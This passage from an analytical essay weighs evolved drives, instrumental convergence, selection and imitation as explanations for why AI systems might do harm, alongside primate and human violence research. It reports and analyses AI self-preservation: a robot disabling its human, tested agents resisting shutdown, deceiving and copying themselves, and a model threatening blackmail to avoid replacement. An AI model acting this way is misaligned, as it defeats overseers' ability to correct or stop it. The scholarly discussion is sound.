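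### Rivals who keep the peace

The structural view also has trouble explaining peace. Waltz objected to blaming human nature for the war of 1914 because human nature was the same in 1910, when there was peace. That objection also applies to anarchy, which was the same in both years. Fearon makes a similar point about the advantage of striking first. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in this advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before July. He concludes that the advantage is more likely to make other disputes harder to settle than to cause wars by itself.

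Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that the causes of war Fearon accepts are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Waltz could accept this, since he claimed only to explain why wars recur. But Gartzke's argument limits what anyone can infer about a particular pair of rivals, human or artificial, from the fact that no one polices them.

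What rivals expect of each other also matters. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that five hundred British nuclear weapons are less threatening to the United States than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends of the United States and the North Koreans are not. All three countries exist in anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them, but anarchy does not determine who is a friend. A theory based only on anarchy and weapons therefore cannot explain the difference in threat.

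The best evidence that people can escape such situations comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compares communities that share fisheries, pastures, forests and water. One case is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers competed for the best spots in the early 1970s and sometimes fought over them. After years of trial and error, they listed the usable spots and began drawing lots for them each September. Every day each boat moves to the next spot, so everyone gets a turn at the good ones. Cheating is hard to hide because the fisher whose turn it is will be there to object.

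Ostrom found common features in the arrangements that lasted. It was clear who had a right to the resource. The users had a say in the rules, and the monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Groundwater users near Los Angeles made a similar arrangement. They negotiated limits on pumping through the courts, and an official reports how much each of them takes. Ostrom also described failures, such as the fishery at Bodrum, also in Turkey, so a shared interest in rules does not guarantee that anyone will make them.

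These cases show that people who share a scarce resource are not bound to ruin it or fight over it, but they fit the broader view that situations matter. The fishers changed the rules while their nets, appetites and need for income stayed the same. Waltz also accepts in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory stops applying when the conditions it assumed have changed. It is harder to say when rivals can change those conditions themselves. Repeated dealings help, because someone who cheats at Alanya has to face the same neighbours the next week. Fearon points out that they do not help when one betrayal can remove a rival for good, as with his gunslingers, because a dead man cannot retaliate. The same would apply to machines that could permanently disable a competitor.

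The resource users Ostrom studied were also all human. They could feel ashamed of cheating and angry at cheats, and those feelings may partly explain why they watched one another's boats. An agent built without evolved drives might lack those feelings. It could still work out that rules would be worthwhile, but checking on others takes time and benefits everyone, so each agent would have a reason to leave that work to the rest.

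## The case that goals, selection or human data can replace evolved drives

LeCun answers the structural argument by saying that AI has no wish to compete with people for resources. Other researchers think a machine could acquire such a wish without biology. Some argue that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and keep running. Some expect competition between developers to favour selfish programs, and others point out that language models learn from text written by people with evolved drives.

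### Survival as a means

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich quote a 2008 prediction by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro that AI systems "will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly construct them otherwise. Omohundro's agent reasons that it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so survival is an *instrumental goal*, a means to whatever else the agent wants, and not a drive in the sense used here. Suppose the well controller could foresee that its owner would unplug it in July, and could prevent it. Staying plugged in would serve its one goal, because the soil would dry out without it.

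In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same things because those things would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his examples: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Resources matter most for the structural argument, because a program that proves theorems and one that sells shoes have no reason to conflict unless both need the same computers.

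The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what it will do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently, which the most alarming forecasts require. The first objection applies to small harms as well as large ones, but the second matters less here, because an agent that robs one rival of its water has already done harm.

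### Counting outcomes

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the thesis. They describe the agent's world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for being in each state. They ask which actions would be best under most of the rewards the agent might have, rather than choosing particular rewards.

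Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to permanent shutdown, and the right door leads to three rooms, any of which the agent can settle in. The agent cares only about where it ends up in the long run. If we draw the values of these four outcomes at random from the same range, each is equally likely to be the highest. The right door is therefore the best choice three times in four, even though nobody gave the agent a wish to survive.

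The result doesn't depend on drawing values at random. We can assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, one given resting place never has the highest value in more of the assignments than all the others together, whatever list of values we start from.

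"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible rewards. If the reward for each outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent with only one possible outcome can expect 1/2, while an agent that can pick the better of two can expect 2/3. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other end states. Most ways of rewarding the game's states therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the real scoring system.

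How patient the agent is also matters. An agent that cared only about its next step would compare shutdown with the corridor itself, and each would be the better choice half the time. The three rooms beyond the corridor would give it no reason to avoid shutdown.

### What the count leaves out

Choosing the right-hand door harms nobody unless someone is standing in the doorway or needs one of the rooms, and those are facts about the situation. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also point out that their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite worlds, that even superhuman programs are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of picking them at random.

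Thorstad challenges the use of state counts to predict what an agent will do. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has a hundred states and the corridor still has three rooms, the best outcome lies in Dreamland 100 times in 103. Perhaps most agents would go there, in which case designers have an easy way to keep them from doing harm. More plausibly, a sensible agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are all much the same. In that case, the number of states an option leads to is weak evidence of whether the agent will choose it, and the same applies to shutdown.

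He also objects that an agent acts on the values it has. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if it would have acted differently with its values shuffled. The count is informative only if training resembles a shuffle in some relevant way, and the theorem does not show that it does.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires and finds that they produce only biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards choices that offer more choices later. The last bias fits the example of the two doors. But *The Veto Variable* quotes his conclusion that "we should not give better than even odds" to an agent making choices that promote its own survival. Other philosophers doubt the bias towards keeping one's desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that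 an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals.

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the theorem, has since added cautions. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls it a misconception that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. Reward is a signal that changes a program during training, and the resulting program need not have reward, or anything else in particular, as its goal. He also calls the focus on optimal behaviour "misleading as an alignment frame", that is, as a way to think about whether AI will do what people want. He prefers his follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which extends the result to many ways of making decisions that are not optimal. They need only be "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting can redirect them from one outcome to another. This removes one objection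 to the original theorem, but we would still need to know which settings real training tends to produce.

The mathematics supports the conclusion that a preference for staying in operation can arise from ordinary goals, without any instinct. But the figure of "three times in four" applies only to the example and is not a forecast for real machines.

### Fetching the coffee

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook discussion that began in September 2019, when LeCun posted his *Scientific American* article with Zador. A commenter, Elliot Olds, complained that LeCun had never directly addressed the claim that power and survival are useful for almost any goal. Stuart Russell then described a toy world in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in this world might switch the robot off, and the robot has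 a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot will press the button even though it has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off on the way. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. If the robot cares only about the coffee, pressing the button is better however small the risk is.

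LeCun replied that once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no more reason to survive and anyone can turn it off. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent not to leave themselves a way to add more safeguards later. He also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses. People could build a second machine solely to neutralise it, and he thought this specialised machine would always win if both had similar computing power.

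The reply about safeguards works in the example, since any penalty above 0.01 for pressing the button would stop the robot from pressing it. But the safeguard, like LeCun's later kitchen-knife rule, is needed only because a robot can do harm without a bad instinct, which is Russell's main point. The reply about finished tasks holds for a single cup of coffee, but not for a robot ordered to bring coffee every morning. It also wouldn't protect someone who wanted to switch the robot off before the coffee came.

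Zador questioned whether switching off the human would be the robot's best plan. He argued that attacking people would be risky because they would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. A robot powerful enough to ignore those threats would have many other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that switching off the human is the best plan in the world he had described, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Zador is right that a different world could change the robot's choice, but this supports the structural view, because if a robot behaves well only when it expects retaliation, its safety depends on people's ability to retaliate.

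LeCun compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would build such a car. He also thought instrumental goals were much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans, which do not live in groups, would try to dominate each other. This is not a strong example, because an animal that lives mostly alone may have little to gain from dominating others.

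When the AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that do not share human values, Russell replied that people do it all the time, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and that laws and education have corrected bad objectives for millennia. He argued that machines should be easier to correct than people, because engineers can change their objectives directly. Russell took the Facebook case as evidence for his side, since the company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. When LeCun said that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be explicitly designed, Russell answered that nobody had designed fossil-fuel companies to cause climate change.

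Bengio concluded that the disagreement was about whether people can handle the mismatch between a machine's objective and human values. He suggested that a 99.9% probability of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. He also worried that more capable systems can more easily exploit such a mismatch and do more damage before anyone reacts. By this point LeCun and Zador were relying much more on brakes, police robots and corrections than on the absence of instincts.

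Turner later wrote on TurnTrout that the debate was "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given the real world and the objectives an AI might plausibly have. That is the right question for estimating the risk. Russell's robot example is an answer to the narrower question of whether an agent needs an instinct to have a reason to attack.

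LeCun also argued in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That is no longer true. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes agents that, in tests designed to provoke such conduct, resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this to goals combined with tools and awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct.

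### Goals that expire

Boudry answered the instrumental argument in a later essay for Human Progress. He thinks it relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". Evolved animals have lasting goals that they carry from one situation to the next, and staying alive serves nearly all of them. A chess program has the goal of winning in a much weaker sense. It can't win if it's unplugged, yet it never resists being switched off, even one move before checkmate. Boudry recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and that new instructions always override. Designers could add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero.

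The chess program shows that having a goal is not enough to produce self-preservation. It is less useful as evidence about more capable agents, because it can only make chess moves and has no representation of the plug. An office assistant that can read email, move files and start programs on other computers could learn of a planned shutdown and act to prevent it, even if its goal is just as narrow.

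Boudry's recommended goals would remove much of the incentive that Omohundro described, as would short horizons in the two-door example. But developers may not use either, since a company may want an agent that works on a project for months and deals with interruptions by itself. Turner's caution about reward also applies to Boudry's zero-reward rule. If a reward function does not specify which goals a program ends up with, writing "never resist" into it does not guarantee that the program won't resist.

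### Breeding machines

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI is subject to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument before criticising it. Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals differ, some kinds survive or reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three, because AI systems differ from one another, companies copy some of them more than others, and new versions inherit much from old ones.

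Hendrycks then argues that selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves in special circumstances, such as when animals help their relatives or can expect a favour in return, and he doubts that these will hold between people and far more capable machines. Companies and governments must use the most effective agents available to keep up with their rivals, and Hendrycks expects such agents to be deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. As with Alexander's rats, such traits can spread without any individual changing its mind.

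As an invented example, suppose one copy in a hundred of a trading program breaks the rules whenever it can get away with it. It earns more, so firms copy it 1.2 times as often as the honest version. After 26 rounds of copying, more than half of all copies are cheats. Now suppose inspectors find and delete a quarter of the cheating copies in each round. The cheats then multiply at 0.9 times the rate of the honest copies (1.2 × 0.75) and gradually disappear. Both cases satisfy Lewontin's conditions, so those conditions alone are not enough to predict which kind of program will become more common.

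Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but that his conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses with a purpose. They think AI development looks more like domestication, because people decide which systems to build, change, release and withdraw. Dogs also meet the broad definition, since they vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people. Engineers also make large deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival companies, whereas evolution mostly proceeds by small, undirected changes within a line of descent.

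Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power, both dangerous technologies, became safer in competitive industries. Airlines advertise their safety and investigate accidents thoroughly, and an airline that neglects safety can go out of business. The security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its designers understand it less well. But breeders managed for centuries without knowing genetics, though their crops sometimes turned out poisonous.

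The airline example is limited because the passengers who choose the airline also die if the plane crashes, which gives them every reason to select for safety. A firm that buys a sales agent may profit when the agent deceives other people. Buyers will select against harm to themselves more reliably than against harm to strangers, just as each fish farmer in Alexander's story had little reason to spare the neighbours. Protecting outsiders requires institutions such as regulators or courts. Domestication does not guarantee safety either, as Boudry and Friederich themselves point out. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army may want lethal machines.

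Boudry and Friederich also describe how AI systems could stop resembling domesticated animals. Animals go feral when people no longer control their breeding. An AI system would go feral if it copied itself without human supervision, and blind selection could then take over if the copies varied and competed for computing time or money. This could happen through human error, or someone could set up such a contest on purpose, like the "Robotic Park" that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined, in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes them. They agree with Hendrycks that, after many generations, such machines would probably strive for dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

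Self-improving AI is a less clear case. Boudry and Friederich argue that such systems would redesign themselves with foresight, so selection would still not be blind. That is reassuring only if the criteria the systems use include people's interests.

Selection would also work less well if an AI understood which traits its breeders wanted and faked them. Boudry and Friederich object that this explanation is circular, because the AI must already be selfish to want to deceive its breeders. That would be true if selfishness could come only from selection, but an AI could first be motivated to deceive by an instrumental goal or by imitating people. Boudry and Friederich leave the instrumental argument outside the scope of their paper, so their reply to Hendrycks does not rule out an instrumental motive.

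### What machines learn from us

Bengio said on the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos in 2026 that AI systems learn first by imitating people, "and so they acquire a lot of human drives", including the wish not to die. He was referring to pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. In stories, news reports and memoirs, people who learn that someone means to kill them generally plead, bargain, run or fight. A model has to learn this pattern to predict such text well. Developers then train the model to be a useful assistant and may give it tools, but the pattern can still affect what it does. LeCun also said in 2026 that language models emulate the people who wrote their training text.

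Training on human text weakens an important premise of the 2019 article, that AI did not develop a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. The people who wrote that text did go through natural selection, and their motives show in their writing. Software trained on it can pick up those motives without having evolved itself.

LeCun and Zador could accept this and still blame evolved drives. They could argue that a machine trained only on videos of the physical world, for example, would lack those drives. But it would still have goals, and the instrumental argument would still apply to it.

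People have written about remorse, promises and returned wallets as well as murder, so a model trained on their writing may learn restraint as well as harm. It might also have some counterpart to the shame and anger that may have kept Ostrom's fishers honest. If models imitate people, we should therefore expect them to behave like us, which could be better or worse than how a machine trained without human text would behave.

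Boudry accepts that models imitate people but doubts that they acquire lasting motives. In Human Progress, he discusses a test in which Claude, a model made by Anthropic, threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. He thinks the model was continuing a story in which nearly every detail pointed towards blackmail, including colleagues who mourned the coming shutdown like a friend's execution. Yet he also thinks that role-play can amount to deception in practice, and he would not give today's agents unrestricted access to email or a bank account. A threat that a model makes in character can coerce its victim as well as any other, so it counts as harmful conduct in this report. If Boudry is right, removing the scenario's dramatic details should remove most of the blackmail, whereas a model with something like a drive should still resist replacement without them.

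Bengio's second reason for such behaviour, given in the same interview, was that an agent has to preserve itself to complete almost any mission. One could separate the two reasons by telling an agent that its replacement will continue exactly the same task. An agent that cares only about the task would then have no reason to resist replacement, but one that has learned a fear of death from people might still resist.

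The two reasons also call for different remedies. The temporary goals Boudry proposes would deal with the mission but might not affect a learned fear. Bengio's remedy is to stop building AI that imitates people. He is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system with no aim except to give truthful answers. It could estimate how likely another AI's action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability exceeded a limit people had set.

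### What each view predicts

These explanations can all be partly true, but each would lead us to expect different evidence. Reward-trained agents, which learn by trial and error with no human text, are especially useful for telling them apart. In language-model agents, goals, selection by developers and human text may all affect behavior at once.

| Explanation of harm | Experiments on people | Change of institutions | Reward-trained agents | Language-model agents |
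|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved drives | Temperament matters in every situation | Less harm, but rivalry for rank continues | Little harm unless the reward is for harming | Little harm, unless human text passes on the drives |
| Competition and scarcity | Ordinary people do harm under pressure | Large changes in conduct among the same people | More harm as resources run short | More harm as resources run short, whichever model is used |
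| Instrumental goals | Harm when it serves a purpose | Less harm if penalties outweigh the gain | Harm when a rival or an off switch blocks the reward | Resistance to shutdown while a task is unfinished |
| Selection | No specific prediction | Conduct shifts as rules change what gets copied | Harm spreads if harmful variants leave more copies | Depends on what developers and buyers favour |
| Imitation of people | No specific prediction | Models respond to rules much as people do | No harm from this source | Humanlike harm and restraint, sensitive to how the scene is framed |

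## How far biology explains human and primate violence

An inherited tendency to aggression could operate all the time, like the heartbeat, or only under certain conditions, like sweating. Lorenz thought the urge to fight arises even when nothing provokes it. The alternative is a conditional strategy, an evolved readiness to fight when the animal is likely to gain more than it loses. If Lorenz was right, a change of circumstances should mostly redirect an animal's aggression, whereas if aggression is conditional, the amount should change too.

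### Killing across the mammals

In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) compared species to look for an inherited component. They compiled the causes of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share caused by members of the animal's own species. The average was about 0.3%, and almost 40% of species had at least one such killing on record. Related species tended to have similar rates, which were low in bats and whales and higher in primates. Based on humans' place in the mammal family tree, Gómez and colleagues predicted that people would cause about 2% of human deaths, between six and seven times the mammal average.

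Gómez and his colleagues then compared this prediction with data from about 600 human populations. Prehistoric bands and tribes came close to the predicted 2%. Chiefdoms and most historical periods were above it, and state societies were below it. The populations' shared mammalian ancestry cannot explain these differences. Gómez said in the Popular Science article *How Humans Evolved To Hurt Each Other* that we can alter the level of violence "by changing our social environment". The prehistoric figures are uncertain because they come partly from skeletons, and many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone.

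The 2% also combines very different acts, from infanticide to war. In *Origins of violence*, Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) tested whether different kinds of aggression evolve together in 100 kinds of group-living primate, including humans. Species whose adults kill adults from other groups also tended to kill adults within their own group, with a correlation of about 0.5. But species that threatened, chased or hit each other more often were not clearly more likely to kill. This counts against Lorenz, because if one drive lay behind all aggression, the species that fight most often should also be the most likely to kill. The comparison is rough, though, because it records only whether a species has ever killed in a given way, not how often.

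### When chimpanzees kill

Some anthropologists think chimpanzees kill one another because people have disturbed them, for instance by clearing forest or giving them food. In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) tested this explanation against the idea that killers gain territory, food or mates. They combined records from 18 chimpanzee communities, covering 426 years of observation, and four bonobo communities, covering 92 years. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees. Researchers had seen 58 of these, inferred 41 from good evidence and only suspected the rest. The bonobo records contained one suspected killing. If bonobos had killed at the chimpanzees' average rate, their records would contain about 21 seen or inferred killings.

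Human disturbance explained little of the killing among chimpanzees. The highest rate was at Ngogo in Uganda, a relatively undisturbed site where nobody had fed the animals, and there were no killings at Bossou, the site people had altered most. A statistical model based on population density and the number of adult males had 6.8 times as much support as one based on three measures of human impact. It is less certain which of those two factors mattered, because only density had a clear effect when Ngogo was excluded, and only the number of males did when Wilson and colleagues added the suspected cases.

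Males made up 92% of the attackers in these killings. Of 99 victims, 62 came from other communities, though chimpanzees rarely meet their neighbours. In attacks between communities where the numbers are known, attackers typically outnumbered defenders eight to one. Wilson and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees kill to remove rivals when they can do so at little risk to themselves. Similarly, in the earlier table of war costs, a small prize was enough to start a war once those costs were low. Because rates of killing vary so much between populations, *Natural born killers* (2014), a university press release on the research, describes killing as "not inevitable" even in chimpanzees.

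Chimpanzees can gain a great deal by killing their neighbours. Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, and in 2009 they took over land that enlarged their territory by 22%. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares the three years before the expansion with the three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's risk of dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. Fruit was no more plentiful within the territory, so a better fruit supply there does not explain the change. Ngogo's own males fathered all the infants, so the killers shared in the benefit. However, the study compares a single community before and after the expansion, and something else may have changed at the same time.

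A chimpanzee doesn't need to foresee the costs and benefits of an attack. If males that attacked isolated neighbours left more descendants, selection could have favoured a motive to attack whenever the odds were good. The costs and benefits would then explain why the motive evolved, and the motive would cause the attack. Because circumstances can trigger a drive, evidence that killing is conditional isn't evidence that drives are absent.

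### A community that split in two

The Ngogo chimpanzees later split into two groups, and one attacked the other. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the split through 30 years of observations. For two decades the animals had moved freely between loose clusters. In 2015 the Western and Central clusters began to avoid each other, and by 2018 they were separate groups with their own territories. Over the next seven years the Western group killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants from the Central group. Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026) reports four more deaths in 2025 and 2026.

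This is close to a natural version of the second test, since many of the same animals lived in the same forest before and after their relationships changed. The cause of the change is less clear. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community Leads to Deadly Violence* mentions the deaths in 2014 of several males who may have linked the clusters, and a shift in the male hierarchy in 2015. In the same article, Aaron Sandel, who led the study, cautions against calling the conflict a civil war. He also argues that if chimpanzees can divide and kill without language, ethnicity or ideology, these may matter less in human wars than people assume.

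The only earlier report of such a split came from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s. Sceptics could attribute that split to the food that researchers had provided, but nobody fed the Ngogo chimpanzees. Anne Pusey, who worked at Gombe, told Michigan Public that the Ngogo split was "uncomfortably familiar" (*What a chimpanzee 'civil war' can teach us about how societies fall apart*, 2026).

The split also makes it harder to blame violence on hunger. Cohen (2026), in *What plunged these chimps into civil war?*, reports that the violence arose without a shortage of resources, and Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war' after their group split apart* describes the habitat as rich. But plenty of fruit can support a dense population with many males, and mates and high rank can be scarce even when food is not. A defender of evolved drives can argue that chimpanzees want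 mates and rank because of their evolutionary history.

### Are bonobos gentler by nature?

In *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees*, Weiler (2014) reports that the primatologist Frans de Waal accepts that chimpanzees are violent by nature. But de Waal notes that bonobos are just as closely related to us and often mingle peacefully with their neighbours. Chimpanzee behaviour alone therefore cannot show what humans inherited.

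Bonobos are also aggressive, however. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared nine groups of chimpanzees with 13 groups of bonobos, all in zoos. This resembles the first test, with different agents in similar situations. Across 3,243 aggressive acts, the study found no overall difference between the species, even when it counted only acts with physical contact. The species did differ in who attacked whom. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than female chimpanzees, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive, and female bonobos attacked males more often than female chimpanzees did. Groups of the same species also varied widely. Studies in the wild have produced conflicting results. One found about three times as much aggression among male bonobos at one site as among male chimpanzees at Gombe,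 while another, at different sites, found more physical aggression among the chimpanzees.

Zoo groups are fed by keepers and have no neighbours to raid, so they cannot show whether bonobos would kill strangers in the conditions where chimpanzees do. In the wild, bonobos' food is more abundant and more evenly spread than chimpanzees', which lets females stay together and form coalitions against aggressive males. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* reports that wild females win 61% of their conflicts with males, with large differences between communities. A male bonobo that starts a fight may therefore be less likely to win than a male chimpanzee. Females may also have preferred gentler males over many generations, in which case the situation changed the animals' biology. Present evidence does not distinguish between these two explanations.

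Encounters between bonobo communities can also end in death. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes the first recorded case of its kind. In August 2024, four females and a male from one community in the Democratic Republic of Congo attacked a mother from another. Members of the attackers' community then carried off her 52-day-old infant, which died the next day. A young male had handled it roughly, but an adult female had held it and moved its head towards her nipples. The researchers think the death was a by-product of the attack and not its aim.

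### What testosterone does

LeCun and Zador linked the urge to dominate to testosterone. If they are right, people with more of the hormone should be more aggressive. Geniole and colleagues (2020) tested this in a meta-analysis. *Moderating and mediating mechanisms of the association between endogenous testosterone and aggression in youth* reports that they found only a very weak association between aggression and a person's usual testosterone level, and a somewhat stronger one between aggression and changes in that level. Both associations were statistically significant only in men. Geniole and colleagues also pooled experiments that gave people testosterone, and found no statistically significant effect on aggression on average.

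By contrast, a newer meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials with 562 healthy men found that anabolic-androgenic steroids, a group of drugs that includes testosterone, increased self-reported aggression (Chegeni and colleagues, 2021, *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males*). Dose may explain part of the disagreement. *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly* describes one trial in which 600 mg a week made some healthy men more aggressive, and another in which 200 mg a week did not increase aggression in men whose bodies made too little testosterone.

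Expectations about testosterone also affect mood and behaviour. In one of the trials Chegeni and colleagues reviewed, nine men took testosterone, nine took a placebo and nine took nothing, and the placebo group reported the most anger and irritability. In *Prejudice and truth about the effect of testosterone on human bargaining behaviour*, Eisenegger and colleagues (2010) separated the effect of the hormone from the effect of believing one had taken it. They gave about 120 women either testosterone or a placebo and had them bargain over money, with one player proposing a split and neither getting anything if the other refused. Women who had taken testosterone made fairer offers on average, but women who believed they had taken it made less fair offers, whatever they had actually taken. One explanation for the fairer offers is that testosterone makes people care more about status, and having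 an offer rejected is embarrassing.

Testosterone's effect on men's aggression may depend on provocation. In *Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males*, Wagels, Votinov and colleagues (2018) gave 103 men testosterone or a placebo before a competitive task with a provoking opponent, and testosterone strengthened their reactions. In another trial of 114 men, testosterone made no difference on average, but its effect varied with the men's personality scores. More testosterone therefore does not always mean more aggression. But these experiments last minutes to months and involve adults, so they cannot rule out that testosterone earlier in life helps produce lasting sex differences, such as the one among chimpanzees that kill.

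### Hot and cold aggression

The anthropologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes *reactive* from *proactive* aggression. Reactive aggression is an emotional response to a threat, insult or frustration, as when a driver punches someone who has scratched his car. Proactive aggression is a deliberate attack for some reward, as in a planned robbery. *Honor in the Wild* summarises Wrangham's view that self-control restrains reactive aggression but aids proactive aggression by helping people wait for the right moment to attack.

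Wrangham thinks humans became calmer partly through planned killing. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression in the Context of Human Self-Domestication* (2019), he builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's idea that men in small societies banded together against any man who tried to rule by force. Language let them plot, so they could kill a stronger man at little risk. Over many generations, this would have removed hot-tempered bullies and favoured people who could plan. Wrangham's *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (2021) dates the start of this process to shortly before 300,000 years ago, partly because human skeletons became lighter afterwards. The fossils are consistent with this hypothesis, but nobody can observe the executions it depends on.

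*Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that researchers dispute a strict division between the two kinds, and that both occur in the same person. A robber may plan a theft calmly and then shoot a guard in panic. Still, one kind can occur without the other, which matters for LeCun and Zador's argument. Removing anger from an agent would prevent the punch over the scratched car, but the robbery requires only something worth taking, a plan and no sufficient reason to refrain. Evolved wants often supply the reason for a robbery in people, and an assigned goal might do so in a machine.

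Planning can also make violence less risky. Majolo and colleagues suggest that primates kill adults less often than infants partly because killing adults is riskier and benefits from cooperation and advance planning. Intelligence can help an agent work out when it can attack safely, even if LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence creates no wish to dominate.

### The calmer baboons

The best-known evidence that a group of animals can become less harsh comes from olive baboons in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve. In the early 1980s, males from a group called Forest Troop began raiding a rubbish pit at a tourist lodge. Another troop already fed there, so only the more aggressive males went. Infected meat then caused a tuberculosis outbreak. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) reports that the outbreak killed every Forest Troop male that ate at the pit, which was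 46% of the troop's adult males, and no other member of the troop. The surviving males were unusually unaggressive, and there were now about two adult females for every adult male.

Males leave their home troop at adolescence and join other troops. By 1993 every adult male in Forest Troop had arrived after the outbreak, but the troop was still calmer. Sapolsky and Share compared ten of its males with 31 from another troop and 19 from Forest Troop before the outbreak.

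| What they measured | Forest Troop, 1993–1996, against the comparison groups |
|---|---|
| Overall rate of male aggression | Similar |
| Frequency of contests over rank | Similar |
| How long the top male kept his place | Similar, about a year |
| Attacks on females | Less common |
| Harassment of males far down the hierarchy | Less common |
| Grooming between males and females | More common |
| Stress hormones in low-ranking males | Not raised, unlike before the outbreak |

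The males had not stopped fighting. They fought mostly with close rivals and picked less on animals that could not fight back.

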